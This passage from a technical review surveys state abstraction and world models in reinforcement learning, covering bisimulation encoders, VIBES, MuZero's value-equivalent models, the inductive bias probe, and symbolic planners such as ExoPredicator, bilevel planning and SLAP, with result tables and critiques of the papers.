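Most of the five methods combine distance training with other training goals, so it is unclear from their overall scores which part helps. The agent's behaviour also affects the denoising factor, because an agent that keeps returning to similar poses can get a high factor without a better encoder.

Luo and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder that had no influence on the agent. In six tasks with numerical inputs, a SAC agent collected the experience, and the encoder learned from it using only one method's distance loss, the mismatch that distance training tries to reduce. These encoders removed some noise, but less than an encoder trained by self-prediction. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor, and adding reward prediction to self-prediction also made little difference.

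Another experiment on the same six tasks tested layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each representation to a standard average and spread and can then apply a learned adjustment. The table gives average scores over the six tasks with very strong noise.

| Method | Distance loss | Reward prediction | Self-prediction | Score without layer normalisation | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
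| SAC | No | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | No | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's score and brought it level with SimSR. It made no difference to SimSR, which already scales every representation to the same length. Removing self-prediction from SimSR sharply reduced its performance. Normalisation and self-prediction therefore seem to explain much of SimSR's advantage. A distance loss also takes time to compute. On images, a DBC update took about twice as long as a SAC update, while a DeepMDP update took 1.4 times as long.

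This evidence is less direct for images, because both the separate-encoder test and the table use tasks where the agent receives numbers instead of images. On images, all the methods except SimSR used layer normalisation, and removing normalisation made every method much worse. SAC, DeepMDP and RAP scored well on images, which suggests that an image-based agent can do well with little or no distance training. All the tests used simulated robots and methods based on SAC, so distance training might be more useful in other settings.

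### Results on unseen backgrounds

The training backgrounds came from 817 ten-second driving videos, and the test backgrounds came from 90 others. With every method, agents trained in front of a single photograph did poorly in front of new ones. This is unsurprising, since an agent that has seen only one background has no evidence that the background can change, whereas a video shows it many backgrounds for the same task.

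Performance fell much more on new coloured videos than on new grey ones. SAC lost little reward on new grey videos, although it has no special method for ignoring them. An agent can therefore pass the field's usual test, which uses grey videos, without a distance loss, so earlier successes on that test do not show that the loss was necessary.

### A more sensitive distance

A distance loss might help more if it used a better distance. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual policy-based formula misses important differences between states. In their example, an agent in either of two states chooses at random between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1. The rewarding action differs between the states, but the average reward is 0.5 in both, and the usual distance between them is 0.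 An encoder could therefore merge two states in which the agent should act differently.

Their revised formula compares the rewards for every pair of actions before averaging. The four equally likely pairs have reward gaps of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average gap is 0.5 and the states are no longer equivalent. But the same calculation gives an average gap of 0.5 between one of these states and itself. The definition therefore separates two images that show the same state against different backgrounds whenever the agent chooses randomly between actions with different rewards, even though the method is meant to ignore backgrounds.

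The formula usually combines immediate rewards with later differences using weights that stay fixed throughout training. Zhang and colleagues also change this by having their method learn the weights. They prove that the distances still converge if the weights settle or change slowly enough, and that the revised distance still limits differences in value.

They replaced the original formula with the new one in MICo and SimSR and report significantly better performance. The main comparison covers nine DeepMind Control tasks in their default setting, with three training runs each. It shows that one distance can work better than another, but it does not test whether either removes distractors better than self-prediction with normalisation does.

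### Doing without distances and reconstruction

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, use neither trained distances nor image reconstruction. Their method, VIBES, changes how an agent learns a world model. It trains four networks:

- An encoder turns the history of images and actions into a representation.
- A dynamics model predicts the next representation from the present one and the action.
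- A reward model predicts the reward from the same information.
- An *adversary* also predicts the next representation, but it sees the full history of images and actions.

The encoder, dynamics model and reward model learn to maximise the sum, over all steps, of

log p(next representation | present representation, action)
− log q(next representation | full history)
+ log p(reward | representation, action)

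Here p is the probability from the dynamics or reward model, and q is the one from the adversary. The adversary trains separately to predict as accurately as possible. If it predicts better than the dynamics model, the history contains useful information that the representation has lost.

In a simplified example, a ball is rolling either left or right, and its direction affects future rewards. If the representation leaves out the direction, the dynamics model can give the ball's true next position a probability of only one half. The adversary also receives earlier images, so it can give that position a probability close to 1. The first two terms then add up to log(0.5), or about −0.69. The encoder can raise this sum to 0 by keeping the direction. Leaving out the background does not lower the sum, because neither network has to predict the background if no representation contains it.

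This formula doesn't penalize keeping the background either, as long as the dynamics model can predict it. The pressure to discard it comes from the encoder's limited capacity. Each representation is a list of 50 numbers, scaled to a fixed overall length, and a fixed amount of random noise is then added, which limits how much information it can carry.

Freed and colleagues prove that if a representation can keep everything needed for both predictions, the best solution groups histories by a bisimulation relation. The random noise prevents their encoder from meeting this condition exactly. A second theorem shows that training still pushes the encoder to lose as little of that information as possible, but it gives no limit on the resulting loss of value.

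### How well VIBES works

The Distracting Control Suite adds a background video, changes the robot's colour and moves the camera. Freed and colleagues used its easy setting, with four videos for training and four others for testing. The table gives scores after 500,000 steps, averaged over six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
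| HRSSM (an earlier world model based on bisimulation) | 599 ± 58 |
| CoRe (a world model trained by contrasting images) | 586 ± 38 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead of the adversary | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3 (a world model that reconstructs images) | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |

VIBES had the highest average and the best score on four of the six tasks. Its biggest lead was in Reacher, where an arm must touch a target at a random location. VIBES scored 930, and the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods mainly capture what the robot's actions can change, and so capture too little about the target's position. VIBES has to keep that information because it is trained to predict reward.

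The version without the adversary still predicts rewards and its own next representation, and still scales its representations to a fixed length. It did about as well as the best earlier methods, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that self-prediction and normalisation account for much of the gain. Adding the adversary raised the score by another 95 points. But on the walking task, VIBES scored 574, compared with 744 for CoRe and 639 for the version that reconstructs images.

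Freed and colleagues also found that Reacher images with similar representations often had different backgrounds but the same arrangement of arm and target. Sometimes the whole arrangement was rotated, which doesn't change the movements the arm needs. The encoder had therefore done more to simplify the images than remove the background.

In the other image test, Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm has to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of photographs of real rooms.

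| Method | Learned parameters | Lift the cube | Turn the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, larger version | 10.5 million | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
| DreamerV3, smaller version | 0.7 million | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |

The larger DreamerV3 had the highest scores, but its lead over VIBES was not statistically significant. VIBES used less than a third as many parameters and about half as much experience. Without the adversary, two of the six training runs on the tap task failed, so the adversary may make learning more reliable.

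Training and testing used the same 88 rooms, so this test does not measure performance on unseen backgrounds, but it does show how much detail about the room each model kept. For each image from the cube task, the researchers found the five images from other attempts whose representations were most similar. With DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the room completely would score about 1%. DreamerV3 still performed well, which suggests that a large enough model can do so while keeping a lot of irrelevant detail. Removing that detail may matter most when a model is small or the background keeps changing.

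### What the tests keep the same

In Luo and colleagues' tests with unseen backgrounds, the robot starts from the same range of positions as in training, responds to its controls in the same way and earns reward for the same things. The Distracting Control Suite also varies the robot's colour and the camera's position, but leaves the task and the dynamics unchanged. A high score therefore shows only that the agent is robust to changes in appearance, and in the Atari experiments such robustness did not carry over to changes in the gameplay.

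An encoder that discards irrelevant detail well may be at a disadvantage when the task changes. Freed and colleagues note that VIBES learns what matters for a single reward, so it has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. They suggest that other criteria, such as keeping only what the agent needs to predict value, may suit some purposes better.

The assumption that noise never affects the task is also easier to satisfy in a simulator than outdoors. If a car trains only on roads where shine never affects its braking, its encoder may learn to ignore shine, just as it ignores the colour of passing buildings. But on a wet road, shine would be a sign that the brakes will work less well.

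## Tests of what learned world models leave out

Like an encoder, a world model can leave out details that become important later, and the agent's score may not show that they are missing. Researchers therefore test the models directly, by comparing their predictions with what happens or by training them further on new problems.

### Value equivalence

If an agent uses its world model only to estimate values, the model can be wrong about anything that leaves those values unchanged. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. Value iteration and similar planning methods repeatedly update a provisional value v for every state. For a given policy, the new value of a state is

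average of [ reward + γ · v(next state) ]

where γ is the discount factor and the average covers the policy's actions and the possible next states. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a set of policies and a set of functions v, if this calculation gives the same answer with both models for every policy and function in the sets.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze with one goal to show what a learned world model can get wrong. The best achievable value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so a model can confuse two equally distant squares and still give every action its correct value. If someone adds a second goal closer to one of those squares than to the other, the same model will give wrong values for that goal.

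Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out. When the rewards are known, Grimm and colleagues prove that one policy for each action, and as many independent functions as there are states, are enough to leave only the true transition model. In the small grid, that would mean four policies and 11 functions. This fits the theorems that sufficiently general agents contain world models. An agent with a narrower purpose can use a simpler model. In tests on Four Rooms, Cart Pole and a game of catch, models of limited size produced better policies when trained for value equivalence than when trained to predict the next state.

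### How MuZero learns its model

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known agent with a model of this kind. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules to plan with. It has three parts, which it trains together:

- A representation network turns the current observation into an internal state.
- A dynamics network takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
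- A prediction network estimates the value of an internal state and the probability that the agent will choose each action there.

During training, MuZero runs its model through the actions from a stretch of real play, typically for five or ten steps. At each step, it compares the model's predictions of reward, policy and value with targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The policy target is how often MuZero's search tried each action. The value target is the discounted reward over the next several real steps, plus the search's estimate of what follows. Training does not require the model's internal states to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or the board.

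To choose a move, MuZero searches through possible futures in its model. At each point it tries the action with the highest

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the action's estimated value, p is the probability the policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that point. The factor c sets the weight of the second term. The search therefore begins with actions to which the policy network gives a high probability.

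*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss is an upper limit on one kind of value-equivalence error. This limit is useful only if training makes it low. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with the loss as normally used does not always recover the correct model and value function.

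### MuZero's model on unfamiliar actions

Jinke He and colleagues measured how far a trained MuZero model is from value equivalence. They trained agents on Cart Pole, a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and the Atari game Breakout. They took states from each agent's play, chose sequences of actions, and compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the discounted reward those actions earned in the actual environment.

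When the agent chose the actions, the model's predictions were accurate over a few steps, but the errors grew with each further step, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

Models saved early in training also gave inaccurate values for policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and less obvious in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards. These errors limit planning, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

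MuZero's search partly hides the errors in its learned model. When He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. With the guidance restored, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, and the researchers confirmed in Cart Pole that the model's errors were smaller along the paths it explored.

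These planning tests were harder on MuZero than normal play because the researchers had also replaced the value network, which normally estimates the value of the positions where the search stops, with random play inside the model. The complete MuZero did much better than its policy network alone. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) similarly finds, in two board games and three Atari games, that the internal states become less accurate as the model runs forward, but that planning compensates enough to maintain MuZero's performance.

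### Adding predictions about observations

One possible remedy is to make the model predict more than reward, value and policy. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested this on new levels and new tasks. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, the agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. In Meta-World, a robot arm practised either 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted different ones, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up.

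| Agent | Score on new Procgen levels (maximum 1) | Success on new tasks after practising 10 | Success on new tasks after practising 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero that also reconstructs images | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |

Two other additions worked even better on new levels. MuZero scored 0.64 with self-prediction, and 0.63 when it learned to tell real future observations from unrelated ones. The additions hardly helped with only 10 training levels but helped a lot with 100 or more.

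Plain MuZero failed to learn some information that was useful for its task. In the chase game Chaser, a separate network trained to draw the screen from MuZero's internal states could recover the character's exact position from the current state, but not from the state predicted for five steps later. When MuZero was also trained to reconstruct images, the predicted state still contained the position.

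The extra predictions made no clear difference on new tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's data came from the training tasks, and learning from the rewards in those tasks may have favoured features useful only there. They also note that the agent has to discover what earns reward in the new task, which even a perfect model of the dynamics would not reveal. The experiment leaves open whether a more complete model is useful for new tasks, because the obstacle may have been finding the goal.

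### High scores with inaccurate models

Newer agents can also succeed with poor models. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems on simple simulated tasks: DreamerV3, which reconstructs images; TD-MPC2, which doesn't; and LeWM, which learns its model without rewards and then uses it to plan. They ran each model forward through a recorded series of actions and compared the representation it predicted with the one its encoder produced from the real observations. A consistency of 100% means the two match perfectly.

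The table gives some of their results for a version of Cart Pole in which the agent must first swing the pole upright.

| System | Input | Consistency after 10 steps | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Exact measurements | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | Exact measurements | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
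| LeWM | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward with a model whose predictions were useless after 30 steps as it did with a good model. LeWM failed even though its model's predictions were still accurate at 30 steps, because swinging the pole up takes longer than that.

TD-MPC2 can rely on its value and policy networks when its model is poor. The researchers removed these networks and the reward predictor, then planned with the learned dynamics alone. The agents with accurate models did as well as before, but the image-based agents' scores fell sharply in Cart Pole and Pendulum.

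The recorded actions were random, so some of the inconsistency may come from unfamiliar situations, as in He and colleagues' tests. The planning test is stronger evidence because it measures whether the dynamics are good enough for the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, and their three simple tasks don't show how common the problem is.

### The inductive bias probe

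A network that predicts well may have learned the process behind its data or only useful shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish the two by examining how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. Every learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some possibilities over others when the data leave many open.

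Their simplest example is a counter on a line of five squares. A network sees long lists of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict the next one. If it keeps track of the counter's position, it should treat "right, right, left" and "stay, right" alike, because both lists take the counter from the first square to the second. The probe tests this as follows:

1. The researchers choose a candidate for the underlying state, here the counter's position.
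2. They give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 lists of moves accordingly.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, meaning that they train it further, and record its answers for other lists.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. They measure how consistently the copies give the same answer to lists that end in the same position, and how well they distinguish lists that end in different positions.

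Both measures run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. All the networks predicted legal moves every time, but their scores for treating equal positions alike ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had the lowest score.

### A network that predicts orbits

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

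In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe used simple numerical functions of this state instead of random labels, and compared the network with an "oracle" that was given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

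F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test covering 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that matched the predicted forces. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

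All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the disagreement among the strange formulas suggests that no short formula described the network's predictions well, rather than that the network contained five laws of gravity.

The larger test also favoured the oracle, which was given the masses. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the motion, and the formula was still wrong (m₁/eʳ). The solar-system test avoids the problem because the researchers rescaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, which cancels the masses, so it is the clearest evidence that the network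 did not use Newton's law when it learned to predict forces.

### Do better probe scores mean better fine-tuning?

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The networks had low probe scores, even though over 99% of their preferred moves were legal. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces. They report that networks with better probe scores did better on these questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

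Those figures omit the plus or minus sign, and the published scores do not support the claim. Combining the two probe scores as the paper describes gives correlations with accuracy of the reported size, but they are negative, so networks with better combined scores were less accurate. Much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained network that scored almost perfectly at distinguishing boards. The score for treating equal boards alike, on its own, does correlate positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8 across the ten networks.

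The transformer's results show how misleading the combined score can be. After it learned to predict Othello moves, its score for treating equal boards alike stayed at about 0.70, and its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet after fine-tuning, it could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. It must have learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

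### Structure that a test can miss

A poor result on the probe may therefore mean that the network lacks the right structure, or that it has the structure but did not use it after 100 examples of a new task. Letcher and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents can hold more structure than they use. They trained a simulated robot arm to move its fingertip to four positions, using a method that learns action values but no explicit world model. They then reversed the usual calculation of values from a model by keeping the agent's values fixed and adjusting a candidate model of the arm until it was consistent with them.

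The extracted model was very accurate, even though the action values were not. The researchers used it to train policies for new goals without further experience of the real task. These policies were nearly optimal even for reaching a target velocity, although the original agent had learned only about positions. In this case, several goals were enough to remove most of the ambiguity of value equivalence.

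Some of the accuracy may come from the extraction method. In a second task, Letcher and colleagues extracted models from one agent trained on positions and another trained on velocities, and the two models were 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The researchers take this as a sign that different goals lead agents to similar models, but the shared errors could also come from using the same method on both agents.

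Another approach is to look for particular quantities inside a network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the orbit network had learned only a rough map of space, apparently because its training data divided each coordinate into 7,000 symbols. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make long predictions more stable. They could read the shape of the ellipse from the internal activity of a network given 100 past positions, and the gravitational force from that of a network given only two, almost perfectly in both cases. The network with the longer history predicted orbits better, so good prediction did not require Newton's force-based account.

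These results do not show that the second network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test, because Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune it to predict forces. Their task was also easier, since the strength of the sun's gravity was always the same and the network had no masses to infer. Finding a quantity inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a related problem when they added errors to a perfect model's dynamics but not to its representation of the current state. They could still read the state perfectly, but the agent's reward fell.

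The inductive bias probe can reveal what a network ignores if researchers have a good guess to test. Vafa and colleagues suspected that their Othello networks grouped boards by which moves were legal, since a network needs to know only that to predict legal moves. The networks had more trouble distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on these boards and 0.63 on boards that allowed different moves. Grouping boards this way is a state abstraction suited to the training task, but the transformer had not merged the boards completely. Otherwise, it could not have learned so well which player had more pieces.

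## Experiments with planners that learn symbols and skills

A symbolic planner is easier to inspect than a neural network because its state abstraction is a written list of facts and its world model is a list of rules. Researchers needed elaborate tests to find out which boards or orbits a neural network failed to distinguish.

### Planning with symbols

The facts come from *predicates*, which are statements about objects that can be true or false. In a world of toy blocks, on(x, y) means that block x is on block y, and clear(x) means that nothing is on x. An *operator* describes a skill by its preconditions, which must be true before the skill starts, and its effects. The operator for stacking x on y might look like this:

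- **Preconditions:** the robot is holding x, and y is clear.
- **Effects:** x is on y, x is clear and the robot's hand is empty. The robot is no longer holding x, and y is no longer clear.

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is on(A, B). The robot can't pick up A yet because A isn't clear. The planner searches for a sequence of skills in which each skill's preconditions hold when that skill starts. It finds one with four steps: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, and stack A on B. The planner doesn't need the blocks' exact positions or the robot's joint angles to find this sequence.

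Since x and y can stand for any blocks, the rules stay the same when someone adds more. Three blocks can form 13 different arrangements of towers and ten can form about 59 million, but the same four operators (pick up, put down, stack and unstack) are enough for both. A bigger problem may take longer to solve, but the planner doesn't have to learn anything new about blocks. The rules fail if a new block behaves differently, for example if it is too heavy to lift and no predicate represents weight.

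Neural networks can also benefit from descriptions in terms of objects. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained networks whose input was a list of facts such as on(A, B). Each network applies the same learned calculation to every fact with the same predicate, so it can handle any number of objects. After training on four to seven blocks, the policy solved all 23 test problems with 8 to 17 blocks. In another domain, a policy trained to move up to nine balls between rooms solved all 20 tests, which had 12 to 50 balls.

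Results were worse in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. The best policy solved 17 of the 22 problems, and its plans were about 77 times as long as the shortest possible ones. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the failures in their harder domains to two causes: the network cannot express some relations, and it is difficult to find a general policy that is also optimal. They address these problems by adding predicates and changing the network's training objective.

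### Choosing symbols to fit the skills

In *On the necessity of abstraction* (2019), George Konidaris argues that a robot needs detailed senses and fine motor control to handle many kinds of task, but that each task is practical to solve only when it is formulated much more compactly. The robot therefore has to simplify both states and actions, and Konidaris argues that the two simplifications should fit together.

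If a robot has skills for opening doors and walking between rooms, its planner needs to represent the conditions under which each skill can start and the conditions that will hold when it finishes. These include whether a door is open, but not the colour of the walls. Konidaris had already proved, with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, that symbols for these starting and finishing conditions are enough to decide whether a sequence of skills will work. Symbols chosen without regard to the skills can be useless, like the one-state-per-room abstraction in Abel's Four Rooms experiment.

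### One learning loop from start to finish

A robot's skills do not directly cause every change around it. A kettle, for example, keeps heating after the robot lets go of the switch. In *EXOPREDICATOR*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present a system that learns predicates together with rules for such events, which they call exogenous processes.

The robot starts with some basic predicates, as well as working skills (such as picking, placing and pouring) and the rules for those skills. A rule for an exogenous process has conditions, an effect, a strength and a range of likely delays. In a task about boiling water, for instance, the robot learned that a jug left under a running tap becomes full after about 33 time steps, and that a full jug on a lit burner becomes hot after about 18.

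The system learns in rounds:

1. The robot collects experience. It begins with one or two demonstrations, and in each round it makes eight attempts at a training task. It follows plans from its current model, or acts at random if it can't find a plan.
2. A language model reads the records and proposes predicates, such as "the jug is full". Each one is a short program that can ask a vision-language model about the camera image.
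3. The system cuts the records wherever a fact changes and groups the pieces by what changed. For each group, the language model proposes a few sets of conditions that might have caused the change.
4. The system scores each proposed rule by how well it predicts the records, with a penalty for complexity, and estimates the delays. It then adds predicates one at a time as long as they improve the score.
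5. The planner searches for a plan with the new model. It skips from one change in the facts to the next, and it can tell the robot to wait.

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated tabletop environments. Each had 50 new tasks with more objects and more complex goals than the training tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Environment | Learned model | Hand-written model | Starting model, no learning |
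|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee: fill cups from a machine | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0 |
| Grow: water each plant from a jug of the right colour | 93.3 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Boil: fill and heat jugs without spilling | 92.7 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Domino: topple the target dominoes | 98.7 | 97.3 | 62.0 |
| Fan: blow a ball through a maze | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0 |

The 62% for Domino is misleading. Some of its tasks are impossible because a target is too heavy to topple, and the robot gets credit for recognising this. A robot with no rule for how dominoes knock each other over declares most tasks impossible, so it often gets this credit.

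Learning took at most three rounds. Each round took between 30 seconds and six minutes on 32 processor cores, and a typical round cost about two US cents in language-model use. A reinforcement-learning method did much worse, even with 1,000 times as many interactions. However, it could not draw on a language model's general knowledge, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of symbols.

The planner needed different delays for different processes. A planner with hand-written symbols and rules but the same delay for every process performed about as badly as one with no learning. In Boil, the robot had learned that water spills when the tap runs with no jug under it, but some of its failures occurred because it had not learned that water also spills when the jug is already full.

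### When the robot cannot carry out its plan

A plan can fail even when every written precondition is satisfied, because the symbols leave out details that affect the result. For example, on(A, B) is true whether A sits squarely on B or hangs over the edge, but a third block placed on A may stay there only in the first case. In the terms of the earlier theorems, the symbol merges states that are not bisimilar.

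In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. A simulated robot arm moved blocks at random 160,000 times, and a network learned to predict how each action would move them. One layer could output only zeros and ones, which became the symbols. The researchers created test problems by carrying out one to five random actions on two to four blocks. The robot had to reproduce the resulting arrangement to within 5 cm.

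A planner that assumed the most common result of each action solved 62% of the problems made with one action, but only 22% of those made with five. A second planner drew 100 versions of the rules, with more likely results appearing in more of them, and looked for a plan in each. It solved 72% and 29%. The probabilities helped, but they came from the robot's random exploration, and the result in a particular case still depended on details that the symbols left out. The fixed weights in the five-state example had the same problem.

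The researchers' remedy is *bilevel planning*, which combines the symbols with a more detailed model:

1. The symbolic planner proposes several plans.
2. A second network, which works with exact positions, predicts where each plan would leave the blocks. The robot tries the plans in order of how often the planner found them, and accepts the first whose predicted result is within 7 cm of the goal.
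3. If no plan passes, the robot searches for one with the detailed model alone.

Plans that passed this check succeeded 94.2% of the time, and plans that failed it would have gone wrong 90.9% of the time. Symbolic planning was enough for about 60% of the problems and took 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 for detailed search. With four blocks, the whole method averaged 4.75 seconds per problem, compared with 8.58 for detailed search alone.

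Bilevel planning saved time but solved no more problems than the detailed search. Its success rate fell from 82% on problems made with two actions to 60% on those made with five, as errors in the detailed model built up. Letting the robot look at the blocks and plan again after each action raised the success rate on five-action problems to 72%. Dogangun and colleagues point out that random exploration rarely produces some of the transitions that long plans need. Both models learn from the same data, so checking plans with the detailed model may not make up for these gaps.

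### Shortcuts that the written skills miss

A plan that works may still be much longer than necessary. *SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must place a block on a spot occupied by a tower of obstacles. The robot's hand-written skills pick up and place one object at a time, so the planner has it dismantle the tower piece by piece. With SLAP, the robot learned to pick up the block, knock the tower aside with a slap and put the block down.

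SLAP looks for pairs of abstract states that no existing skill connects directly. In one such pair from this task, the robot is holding the block in both states, but the spot is occupied in the first and clear in the second. SLAP first tries random movements and discards pairs that these movements rarely or never connect. For each remaining pair, it uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that gets from the first state to the second in as few time steps as possible. The planner can then use these policies as additional skills.

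| Task | Time steps with written skills | Time steps with learned shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Move an obstacle in a flat world | 25.9 | 17.6 |
| Clear a tower | 245.8 | 79.2 |
| Take an object from a full drawer | 352.1 | 165.8 |
| Tidy toys into a bin | 431.8 | 115.2 |

Both planners succeeded in every test, so the results show that shortcuts save time but not that they can make a failing plan succeed. Reinforcement learning without the planner solved none of the last three tasks, even when it could use the written skills. However, learning the shortcuts took a lot of training, about 48 million simulated steps and nine hours for the tower task.

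The shortcuts also worked with more objects. Each policy receives information only about the objects whose facts it is meant to change, so adding other objects does not change its input. The planner can apply a policy to new objects that play the same roles. After training with three stacked obstacles, the robot still found short plans with different numbers of obstacles, other objects on the table, and doubled mass and friction.

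Ignoring objects is riskier when the robot clears a spot by slapping a tower away. The policy treats only some of the obstacles as relevant, although the slap moves the whole tower, and the spot counts as clear wherever else the pieces land. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learned shortcuts make the robot less predictable and suggest adding safety constraints. Their planner also tests each shortcut in an exact simulator before using it, which would not be possible for most real robots.

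### Abstractions written by language models

ExoPredicator uses a language model to suggest parts of an abstraction and chooses among them by how well they fit the data. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) instead asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write the whole abstraction. They gave it a detailed set of predicates and operators and told it what kind of detail to remove. Human experts then scored its changes. The table shows their average score for each type of example.

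| What the model had to simplify | Example | Score for required changes |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of objects | Ignore the view from a hotel room | 99.7% |
| Alternative actions | Replace booking a hotel or an Airbnb with booking accommodation | 97% |
| Sequences of actions | Replace entering a username and password with logging in | 80% |
| Alternative sequences | Replace the steps for teaching on campus or online with delivering a workshop | 61% |

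Most of the errors in the last two rows came from the predicates, because the model had to combine several detailed facts into one. These scores measure how many of the changes were right, but one wrong predicate can spoil a plan. Banihashemi and colleagues did not ask the model to specify how its abstract actions corresponded to the detailed ones, and they did not prove that the abstractions were correct.

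A *refinement mapping* specifies this correspondence. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Cui, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with two grippers that must take balls to their target rooms. The abstract problem has one number, N, for the balls not yet in their target rooms, and three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is carrying a ball, whether it is in a room with a ball to collect, and whether it is in the target room of a ball it is carrying. The mapping defines N as a count over the real balls and rooms, and translates the abstract action "pick" into picking up a particular ball with a particular gripper. A plan that repeatedly collects and delivers a ball until N reaches zero works for any number of balls.

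The abstraction is *sound* if three conditions hold for every real problem it covers:

- The abstract starting state matches the real one under the mapping.
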